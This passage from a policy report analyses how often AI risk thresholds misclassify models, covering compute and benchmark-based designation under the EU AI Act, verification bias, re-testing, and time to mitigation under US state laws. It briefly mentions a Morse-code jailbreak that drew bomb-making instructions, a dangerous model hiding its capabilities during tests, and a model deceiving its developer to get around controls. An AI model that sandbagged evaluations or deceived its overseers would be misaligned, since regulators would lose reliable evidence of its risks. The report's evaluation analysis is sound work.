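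The calculation also assumes that the 8 models are independent. Developers often release several versions of one model, and a test that catches one version will usually catch the others. If the 8 were really four pairs of nearly identical models, the evaluator would have about four independent cases, and the limit would rise to 53 percent. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because harmless models are more common, but 3 wrong designations among 32 harmless models are still compatible with a true rate from 2 to 25 percent.

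*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that the same arithmetic applies to testing a single model. If a model answers 520 dangerous prompts without one harmful reply, its harmful-reply rate on prompts like those is at most 0.57 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a model that replies harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would pass that test 59 percent of the time. More prompts help an evaluator judge that one model, but they do little to show how often the threshold misclassifies models, because each model counts as one observation for that purpose, however many prompts it answered.

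### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let C_FP be the cost of designating a harmless model and C_FN the cost of failing to designate a dangerous one. Designating the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP from possible error, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Designating is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

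p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The probability at which a regulator should act depends only on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model relative to delaying a harmless one. If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad, the regulator should act whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds.

Doctors check whether a cut-off is sensible by working out the trade-off it implies between false positives and false negatives. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* gives two examples that it describes as hard to believe. A doctor who orders a biopsy at a 5 percent chance of cancer must be willing to do 19 needless biopsies to find one tumour, and a patient who waits for a 75 percent chance must think a needless biopsy three times worse than a missed cancer. Anyone proposing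 a threshold for AI models could likewise be asked whether the trade-off it implies is believable.

C_FN, the loss from failing to designate a dangerous model, should include only the harm that designation would have prevented. If the resulting safeguards would stop half of the attacks, C_FN is half the total harm, and the regulator needs a higher probability that the model is dangerous before designating it than if the safeguards would stop every attack.

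Mistakenly delaying a release and mistakenly restricting political speech do very different harm. A mistaken delay costs the developer revenue and keeps a useful tool from users for some weeks, but most of the loss ends when the delay does. A mistaken restriction on campaign messages silences lawful argument in the weeks when it matters, and lifting the restriction after the vote can't undo that. The harm from a missed danger differs too. A model that helps someone release a pathogen could lead to many deaths, whereas the evidence that a persuasive chatbot would change an election result is still limited.

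The next table applies the rule to the 40 models. As an illustration, a missed danger counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the delay, and the two errors count equally for the speech restriction. In practice the two decisions would test for different conditions, but the table uses the same test accuracy for both to isolate the effect of these weights.

| | 8 of 40 dangerous | 2 of 40 dangerous |
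|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 68% | 31% |
| Chance that a passed model is dangerous | 4% | 0.9% |
| Delay release if the chance exceeds about 1% | Delay all 40 | Delay flagged models |
| Restrict speech if the chance exceeds 50% | Restrict flagged models | Restrict none |

"Delay all 40" means that the test is too weak to clear any model when so much is at stake. The regulator needs a better test, possibly a much bigger one. Kaur considers a regulator with the same 100-to-1 ratio who starts at even odds and wants to tell an unsafe model from one that gives harmful replies half as often. If the unsafe model replies harmfully to one prompt in 100, the regulator can clear a model after 915 prompts without a harmful reply. If the unsafe model does so once in 10,000 prompts, the regulator needs 92,097.

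People can reasonably reject these ratios. Someone who thinks a manipulated election would do lasting damage to a country might set C_FN at ten times C_FP and restrict the flagged models in both columns. Someone who thinks wrongly restricting speech is three times as bad as missing a manipulative chatbot would restrict a model only if it had at least a 75 percent chance of being dangerous, and so would restrict none in either column. They disagree about how harmful each error is, which the arithmetic can't settle.

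That judgment depends partly on who makes it. A governing party suffers little of the harm when a restriction silences its critics, so its private C_FP is too low. A developer loses money from a delay but suffers only a fraction of the harm if its model helps an attacker, so its private C_FN is too low. Publishing the ratio before testing any model would make both biases easier to spot.

The rule also implies that the consequences of designation should not all take effect at the same probability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a crude threshold is enough for requiring a developer to register a model, because registration has little downside if the model turns out to be harmless, but that a rule preventing deployment needs careful cost-benefit analysis.

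### Why the truth is hard to observe

A designation is harder to check than an ordinary forecast because it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter weapons safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related test tasks. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. If nobody ever uses the model to build a weapon, the absence of attacks won't show whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.

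Researchers can get around this by switching the safeguards off in a controlled setting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models, including Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

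This is weak evidence that the stricter safeguards were a false positive. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few participants succeeded that they calculate the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further on most of the intermediate steps, and in a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants could switch between three companies' models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of Opus 4. Anthropic never said how much help is "significant", so even a precise figure of 1.4 wouldn't settle whether the designation was right. Few organisations could run a bigger trial for each new model, and by the time this one appeared, developers had released stronger models.

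Errors are hard to detect among models below a threshold because those models get little attention. Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when the result of a test decides who gets the definitive check (*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, 2025). Doctors have usually offered biopsies only to men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, so they learned little about cancer in other men. In one trial, men below a common PSA cut-off had biopsies anyway, and 17 percent of them had cancer (*Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship*).

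This bias can distort the error rates for the 40 models. Suppose investigators study all 10 designated models in depth but only 10 of the 30 others, chosen at random. On average, they find 6.8 dangerous models among the designated ones and 0.4 among the 10 others. If they simply pool these results, the test appears to miss about 6 percent of dangerous models, when it actually misses 15 percent. They also find an average of 3.2 harmless models that the test flagged and 9.6 that it passed, so the false-positive rate appears to be 25 percent instead of 10 percent.

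Reports of real-world harm are a poor guide to false positives and false negatives. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, so the authorities will hear more about designated models than about the rest. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) also argues that a count of incidents means little without the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. Regulators can divide driverless-car crashes by miles driven, but they have no comparable figure for most AI uses. If incidents from undesignated models doubled, the cause could be worse models, better reporting or more use.

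### Ways to estimate the error rates

Investigators can correct verification bias directly by randomly re-testing undesignated models, giving each one some known chance of a full examination. If they examine a third of these models, each missed model they find counts as three in the estimate of total misses. The European Commission could use its new evaluation powers for this. Models just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, should have a higher chance of selection, and each miss found among them should count for correspondingly less.

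The correction works on average but can fail badly when misses are few. Suppose the test caught 7 dangerous models and missed 1, a true sensitivity of 87.5 percent. Investigators who re-test 10 of the roughly 30 undesignated models have a one-in-three chance of including the missed one. If they find it, they count it as three misses and estimate a sensitivity of 70 percent; if they don't, they estimate 100 percent. Both estimates are off by more than 12 percentage points. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, a simulation study, reports the same problem in medicine. Even if all ten re-tests were clean, as many as 6 of the 30 models could still plausibly be dangerous. Random re-testing is therefore better at uncovering a serious failure than at producing a precise rate.

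Evaluators can retest a model once they have learned to elicit more of its capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, that models which fail a bare test often succeed when testers give them tools and better prompts. Some gaps come to light only after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code.

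Retesting older models mostly uncovers false negatives, since better elicitation raises scores. It also raises the question of whether it is fair to judge a past decision using newer tools. If testers find a dangerous ability in 2028 with tools that nobody had in 2026, the original decision was wrong only if the target condition covered abilities that future tools might reveal. A regulator should decide in advance whether the condition covers them, and require developers to keep old models available for testing.

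A second team can test the same models blind, without knowing the first team's results or, ideally, who made each model. This guards against evaluators finding what they expect or what a client would prefer. It can also flag models that the first team passed. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a double-blind prostate study in which men had both a PSA test and a scan, and those who tested positive on either had a biopsy. Correcting for the men who had no biopsy raised the estimated specificity of every test, so the uncorrected estimates were too low, as in the 40-model example.

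If the two teams make independent mistakes, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how many dangerous models both missed. Suppose each team finds 6 dangerous models, and 5 are the same. The second team caught 5 of the first team's 6, so its sensitivity is about 83 percent. If its 6 finds are about 83 percent of all the dangerous models, the total is about 7.2. Together the teams found 7, so they probably missed very few. But two teams that use the same prompts will tend to miss the same models, which makes the estimate of missed models too low.

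Outside teams also need proper access to the models they test. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 models for chemical, biological and hacking dangers and found that silent filtering by providers ranged from 0 to 78.6 percent. Testing a heavily filtered model measures the filter as much as the model, so an outside team could record a false negative for a capability that anyone who stole the model would have.

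An organiser can measure false negatives by including models already known to have the dangerous capability and counting how many the testers miss. The organiser can also include known harmless models to measure false positives. The testers should not know which models are the controls, or they may try harder on them.

Kaur shows why a test must be measured on both dangerous and acceptable models. If a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, the odds that a model is dangerous fall to a ninth of their previous value when the test doesn't flag it. If the test also flags 85 percent of acceptable models, those odds fall by only a third. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build dangerous reference models, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them. In a review of nine public disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found only one rate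 of harmful behaviour reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

Of the four methods, this one gives a usable number fastest, because organisers can make more controls instead of waiting for dangerous models to appear. Testers must catch at least 29 distinct controls, without missing any, to bring the upper limit on the miss rate below 10 percent. Running one control 29 times would show only that testers reliably catch that model. The main weakness is that controls may be easier to catch than dangerous models, especially if a dangerous model recognises the test and hides what it can do.

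### Over- and under-inclusion by compute thresholds

Nobody appears to have published a false-positive or false-negative rate for any compute or capability threshold in force. There are only arguments and some individual cases.

Heim and Koessler accept that a low compute threshold may include too many models and a high one too few, and that some models with high training compute may pose minimal concern. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, warns more forcefully that scrutiny may fall on models above a threshold that are no riskier than those below it. Although Cohere builds models and has an interest in lighter rules, its argument is sound. However, it doesn't show how many such models there are.

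Developers' challenges to the EU's presumption could supply some of the missing numbers, since each challenge the Commission accepts shows that a presumption was wrong. The count would be a minimum, because a developer who finds the duties light may not object. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically skilled regulators could grant exemptions quickly, which would reduce the harm from each false positive. Neither process finds false negatives like N.

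The main argument that compute thresholds miss models they should cover is that training compute doesn't capture some abilities. Developers can improve a model's answers by having it do more computation each time it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on this run-time computing. Brundage and colleagues add that early rules focused on the first stage of training, while later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has become more important. They also point to specialised models, which may be dangerous in one field despite mediocre general scores.

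Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* gives the most concrete examples of harm from systems below the compute threshold. Agencies and employers have used these systems, which need little computing power, in policing, welfare and hiring. They count as false negatives if the threshold is meant to catch any AI that seriously harms people, but not if it is meant to catch only general-purpose models that could cause large-scale disasters. The EU threshold is closer to the second purpose, and other laws cover many of the older systems.

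Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, reply that compute is only a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes a two-stage system that tests models above the threshold and restricts only those the tests show to be dangerous. A false positive then means a round of testing for the developer instead of a delayed release, and this smaller burden justifies a lower cut-off.

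This addresses most of the complaint about over-inclusion, but a dangerous model below the compute threshold never reaches the second stage. To get a first estimate of how many such models exist, the Commission could draw its random re-tests from models between, for example, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and include controls to measure how reliable a pass is.

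## A benchmark-based designation worked through

Training compute is only a proxy for the capabilities that the EU's systemic-risk class is meant to cover. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a way to measure the capabilities themselves. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the paper does not represent the Commission's position. Their method combines a model's benchmark results into one score and compares that score with a cut-off. They also published results for 33 models, so anyone can check how robust the method's classifications are.

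The target condition here is general ability, so a high score shows that a model belongs with the leading models of its time, not that it is dangerous.

### From four benchmarks to one score

The worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains knowledge questions with ten answer options each. GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a larger mathematics set, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The researchers also recommend two benchmarks for agents, which use tools to carry out longer software and machine-learning tasks, but the example leaves them out.

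Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for summarising several related measurements in fewer numbers. They first put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the 33 models' average on each benchmark from each result and dividing by a measure of how widely the results vary. Each model is then a point with four coordinates, one per benchmark, and PCA finds the direction in which these points are most spread out. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from weak models to strong ones. A model's score is its position along this direction, with zero as the average of the 33 models.

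That one direction accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the results. The score mostly omits the rest, such as a model's unusual strength in programming relative to its general level.

The calculation reduces to a weighted sum, with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

The four benchmarks count almost equally despite their different multipliers. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it are closest together, so a one-point difference there means more. A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90.

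The regulator sets the cut-off at the score of a reference model that it considers borderline. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, and described the choice as arbitrary. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that score.

One of the nine is Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Benchmark | Result | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.714 | 2.60 | 1.856 |
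| GPQA-diamond | 0.449 | 3.27 | 1.468 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.603 | 2.30 | 1.387 |
| HumanEval | 0.823 | 1.98 | 1.630 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 1.091 |

The published score is 1.108, because the researchers calculated it before rounding the multipliers. With the rounded multipliers, GPT-4o scores 0.977, below the cut-off that GPT-4o defines. A regulator that wanted developers to score their own models would need to publish the unrounded formula.

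### Screening out weaker models

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in steps, using percentages they call illustrative. They assume that a model scoring below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro lacks high-impact capabilities and needs no further testing. The remaining models are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimums of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that pass both steps are tested on the remaining benchmarks and receive a full score.

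In the published data, 19 of the 33 models drop out at the MMLU-Pro step. The number that drop out at the second step is unclear because the rule doesn't specify whether a model must miss both minimums or just one. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus each miss one. The ambiguity doesn't affect the outcome for either model, since both score only about 0.5 on the full formula, but it could for a borderline model.

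### A margin of seven questions

Qwen2.5-72B is 0.115 above the cut-off. Dividing by the GPQA-diamond multiplier, 3.27, gives 0.035, so a score 3.5 percentage points lower on that benchmark would have put the model at the cut-off. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so this is a difference of about seven correct answers.

A test with 198 questions is not that precise. The standard error, which is the typical error from using a limited sample of questions, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share answered correctly and n is the number of questions. For Qwen, that is √(0.449 × 0.551/198), or about 3.5 percentage points. The model's whole margin is therefore about one standard error on one benchmark.

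The other benchmarks also add some error, mainly HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the full score is about 0.13. A model with a true score of 1.108 would then fall below the cut-off on about one in five new sets of equally hard questions. Mistral Large, at 0.942, is below the cut-off but even closer to it, and three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have brought it into the class.

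GPT-4o's 0.99 is also uncertain, which adds to the uncertainty in the gap between two models. But an unusually hard set of questions lowers every model's result, and this shared error partly cancels when two models are compared. The uncertainty in the gap may therefore be somewhat smaller or larger than 0.13. Repeating the test on the same questions reduces it only slightly. The proposed protocol averages three runs on GPQA-diamond, which reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of the benchmark's 198 questions.

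### How DeepSeek-R1 failed the test

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3. In the published data, V3 ranks fifth of the 33 models and R1 ranks 31st.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
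| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

R1 kept running out of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, before it submitted an answer, and the test counted its unfinished answers as wrong. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out, call the table a proof of concept, and warn that it may contain other such cases.

It probably does. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, solved 80.5 percent of the programming tasks but got less than 3 percent on each of the other three benchmarks. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, has a score of 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates, which may explain some of these odd scores.

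In a real designation, the first screening step would have cleared R1, because its 49.9 percent is below the 65 percent minimum. Testing would have stopped there, before anyone could notice the GPQA-diamond result of 7.1 percent. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, recommend reserving the more rigorous and costly safety tests for models that are above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses. If regulators combined the two proposals, a model that failed the way R1 did could also miss the safety tests.

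The length limit also hurt R1's results most on the hardest questions. If R1 got the same share of its finished answers right as V3 did, it finished about 65 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions but only 13 percent of the GPQA-diamond questions. Reasoning models tend to write more when a problem is difficult, so a tight length limit penalises them most on the questions that best distinguish strong models.

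R1 and V3 are about 4.5 points apart, or more than 30 standard errors. Allowing for sampling error would not have caught this mistake, and neither would adding more questions under the same length limit.

### What the robustness tests cover

Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data and measured how much the ranking changed using Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch as keep their order.

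| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points (standard deviation) | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The study reports two figures for noise of 10 points, 0.72 and 0.82. The figures for removed models are averages over 100 random draws. The researchers conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but they describe the analysis as preliminary.

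The overall ranking does hold up well, but a high Kendall's tau can't show that designations are reliable. A designation depends only on which side of the cut-off a model falls, while tau gives equal weight to every pair of models, including pairs of weak models that nobody would consider regulating. With 33 models there are 528 pairs. If R1 really belonged in fifth place, its fall to 31st would reverse 26 of them, and tau would still be 0.90.

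Removing MATH-level-5 leaves tau at 0.92, but Qwen2.5-72B falls below GPT-4o if the other multipliers stay the same, because its mathematics score had put it ahead. Removing MMLU-Pro puts GPT-4o mini above the full GPT-4o. The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine which borderline models are subject to legal duties, even when the overall ranking hardly changes.

The noise test is less demanding than it looks. Its smallest noise level, 2.5 points, is below the 3.5-point sampling error on GPQA-diamond, though the researchers call even that level a big perturbation. The noise is also random, whereas R1's failure shifted all of its results in the same direction. None of the tests varies the length limit, gives models better tools, adds the two agent benchmarks or accounts for deliberate underperformance.

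Removing models at random doesn't show what happens when a new kind of model arrives, either. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that results from PCA and similar methods shift as the population of AI systems changes, and that the usual sets of benchmarks are too narrow to represent everything models can do. It also argues that reducing models to between one and three underlying abilities is inconsistent with describing their abilities as jagged. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge much of this and recommend that any policy using their method allow for it to be replaced.

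A robust score could still measure the wrong thing. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) analysed what 194,955 benchmark questions cover and argue that established benchmarks were never meant to measure the systemic risks in the EU rules. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the same score to measure danger, but it matters less for the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities", because the law defines those by comparison with the most advanced models.

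### Updating the score every six months

The data are from February 2025, and the models in them are now several generations old. The researchers already considered HumanEval plausibly saturated by May 2025, meaning that it no longer separated the leading models. They generally count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. By July 2025 they also thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. Neither is in the table, but o1-preview is, and using it as the reference would have cut the class from nine models to two.

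Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose a review every six months, possibly with help from an expert group. The regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, move the cut-off to follow the leading models, and revise the instructions for running the tests. It could also add private benchmarks, to reduce the risk that models have seen the questions in training.

Each review would change the scale as well as the cut-off. PCA scores each model relative to the others in the table, so a score of 0.99 in one edition would not mean the same as 0.99 in the next. Scoring a fixed group of older models under both editions would let outsiders see whether a model's status changed because of the model or because of the new formula.

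### What the AI Office has adopted since

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have adopted this score or any other capability score. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the choice of evaluation tools to future delegated acts. The Commission reportedly left the criteria for designating systemic-risk models off its priorities for 2026, though LexisNexis cautioned that it might still adopt them that year.

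The Commission has made more progress on finding people who could do the work. The remit of the Scientific Panel it appointed in June includes model classification and evaluation methods, and the AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to Mätzler. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November in which outside groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about compute and evaluation results.

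In its guidelines, the Commission already asks developers who contest the compute presumption to support their case with actual or forecast benchmark results. It considers these results alongside compute and does not apply a fixed level of capability. A low score helps the developer's case, so the developer has little reason to check whether a broken test run lowered it. The safeguards below would be useful in this procedure even if the EU never adopts a formula.

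### An uncertainty band

A regulator could replace the single cutoff at 0.99 with a band of two standard errors on either side, from about 0.73 to 1.25. Models above the band would enter the class, models below it would stay out if their test runs were valid, and models inside it would need another test. In the published data, the models inside the band are Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro.

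The testing workload looks manageable. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. At that limit, testing four models on four benchmarks would take 48 days of one person's work, which even the AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 people could probably spare. Writing new questions would take more work. To separate Qwen's score from the cut-off by two standard errors, testers would need about five times as many questions, or roughly 1,000 at the level of GPQA-diamond.

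Some models would stay inside the band no matter how long testing continued, so the rule needs a default. The default should depend on which of the two errors does more harm. The duties the EU imposes are mainly evaluation, security and reporting, and applying them to a slightly weaker model does limited harm. That favours treating a model in the band as designated until a re-test clears it. A rule that restricted political speech should have the opposite default.

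The screening steps would have to change too. GPT-4o mini's score of 0.80 falls inside the band, but its 63.2 percent on MMLU-Pro would have ended its testing at the first step. The regulator should set the screening minimums low enough that a model likely to land in the band still gets a full test.

### Checks for failed runs

The most useful check for a case like R1 is to count the questions that ended without an answer. The regulator could void any run in which more than, for example, 2 percent of questions ended that way. It could also calculate two results, one counting all unfinished answers as wrong and the other counting them as right, and clear a model only if both were below the minimum. Under the earlier assumption about R1's finished answers, its two MMLU-Pro results would have been about 50 and 85 percent. Since the higher result is above the 65 percent minimum, R1 would have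 gone on to further testing.

Comparing results with random guessing is another simple check. Guessing gets about 25 percent on GPQA-diamond, which has four options per question, and 10 percent on MMLU-Pro. Five of the 33 models score below one of these levels, including R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and both Llama 2 models. But R1's MMLU-Pro result, the only one available at the first screening step, is far above chance. Comparing R1 with earlier models from the same developer would have worked better at that step, since it scored 26 points below V3.

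The proposed protocol specifies the prompt style, randomness setting and number of runs, but not a maximum answer length. A regulator should set a generous limit, record it with every result, and raise it if models keep reaching it. These checks matter most for low scores, because a technical failure almost always makes a model look weaker than it is.

### Separate entry and exit levels

With a single cut-off and a review every six months, a borderline model could keep moving in and out of the class. If its true score were exactly 0.99 and each review used new questions, it would have an even chance of landing on either side each time. Its developer might have to build a compliance programme, drop it and rebuild it.

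Separate levels for entry and exit would prevent most of this. A model could enter at 0.99, after any re-test, but leave only if it scored below 0.73. A model with a true score of 0.99 would then have about a 3 percent chance of leaving by luck at any one review. Requiring two low results in a row would reduce that chance further, but it would also keep some models in the class for an extra six months.

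The EU's six-month wait for a reassessment already delays when a model designated by the Commission itself can lose that status. A model whose developer successfully contests the compute presumption loses it sooner, but the Commission's guidelines require the developer to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

Raising the cut-off to keep up with the leading models would also remove some models from the class, even though they were as capable as before. Removing them is correct if the class is meant to cover the most advanced models. If it is meant to cover models that could cause serious harm, the regulator should first require evidence that a model is no longer dangerous, for example because defences against its misuse have improved.

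## Time to mitigation

A correct designation protects nobody until an effective safeguard is in place. Time to mitigation is counted from the day the capability is first available, so it includes any time before someone notices the capability. People can disagree about the start and end dates, and a developer that chooses them itself can make the delay look much shorter than it was.

### Five moments

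Suppose a company releases an invented model, P, that can write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. The case then passes through five moments:

1. **Available.** On day 0, the company releases P.
2. **Detected.** On day 18, an outside researcher finds that P can write the attacks.
3. **Designated.** On day 25, the company decides that P has reached its threshold for hacking.
4. **Mitigated in the main product.** On day 28, the company adds a filter to its own chatbot.
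5. **Mitigated in every accessible copy.** On day 49, the last of the other services that offer P adds the filter.

The number of days the company reports depends on which moments it counts between.

| Clock starts when the capability is | Days until the main product is safe | Days until every copy is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 28 | 49 |
| Detected | 10 | 31 |
| Designated | 3 | 24 |

The company could truthfully announce that it had fixed the problem in 3 days, although customers of the slowest service could have used P in attacks for 49 days. The 10 days from detection are a fair measure of the company's response, since its staff couldn't fix a problem they didn't know about. Public exposure starts at release, because an attacker may have found the capability before the researcher did. Counting from designation is the least informative choice and rewards delay. If the company had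 put off the designation until day 27, its reported time would have fallen from 3 days to 1.

The first moment depends on whose access counts, because a company's staff or selected partners can have a capability long before the public does. The last two depend on what counts as "effective". A filter that stops 90 percent of attempts may be enough for one danger but useless for another, so a regulator should set the required level in advance. The moments can also come in a different order. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before any designation, so the time to mitigation was zero if the model was dangerous and the safeguards worked.

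### What the legal deadlines cover

The four time limits below concern giving the government information or access. None of them sets a day by which a safeguard must work.

| Rule | Clock starts | Clock ends | Part of the sequence it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification, two weeks | The model meets the compute threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Developer notifies the Commission | A step towards designation, possibly before the capability exists |
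| US review window, up to 30 days, voluntary | The government gets access | Developer releases the model to trusted partners | Before wider availability |
| California's SB 53, 15 days | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Developer reports it to the state | After detection, and usually after harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, 72 hours | Developer determines, or has reason to believe, that such an incident has occurred | Developer reports it to the state | The same |

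The EU time limit can start early because developers allocate training compute in advance, as the Act explains in *Recital 112* (published by Mishcon de Reya). Later, under *Article 93* (published by the European Commission), the Commission can request mitigation if its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article sets no deadline for mitigation or a recall, and it allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. If the provider offers specific measures, the Commission can make the offer binding, which would be a natural place to set a date.

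The American 30-day window comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to give the government access to models that the National Security Agency has designated for their hacking ability. The window ends when a model is released to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before a public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

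A review like this can protect the public from a problem if the government finds it in that month and the developer fixes it before release. But the order doesn't require the government to finish its tests or the developer to fix any problems found. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't released it.

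The deadlines in the two state laws start much later. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require that harm has already occurred: injury or death from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, injury or death from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer who learns that a released model can help people build weapons has no incident to report if nobody has yet used it for that.

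The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under the act and 15 days under California's SB 53, but the two periods may start at different times, which would widen the gap. If a developer has good reason to believe on day 2 that an incident has occurred and confirms it on day 10, its New York report is due on day 5. Its California report is due on day 25 if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, but SB 53 doesn't define the word. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

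A developer could meet either deadline and still leave the capability available for months. The states might not notice, because the two laws require incident reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not the date a safeguard took effect. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Both states will anonymise and combine the cases, so the summaries will probably reveal little about how fast developers acted.

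Europe comes closer to recording time to mitigation. Providers that follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for some harms. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures, including against the underlying risk. The AI Office could therefore calculate the time from awareness to resolution for each incident, but the reporting rules set no deadline for resolution.

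Companies could set a mitigation deadline themselves. Both state laws require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company promised in its framework to mitigate any newly found dangerous capability within 10 days, the promise would be legally binding, so its lawyers may advise against making it.

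### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

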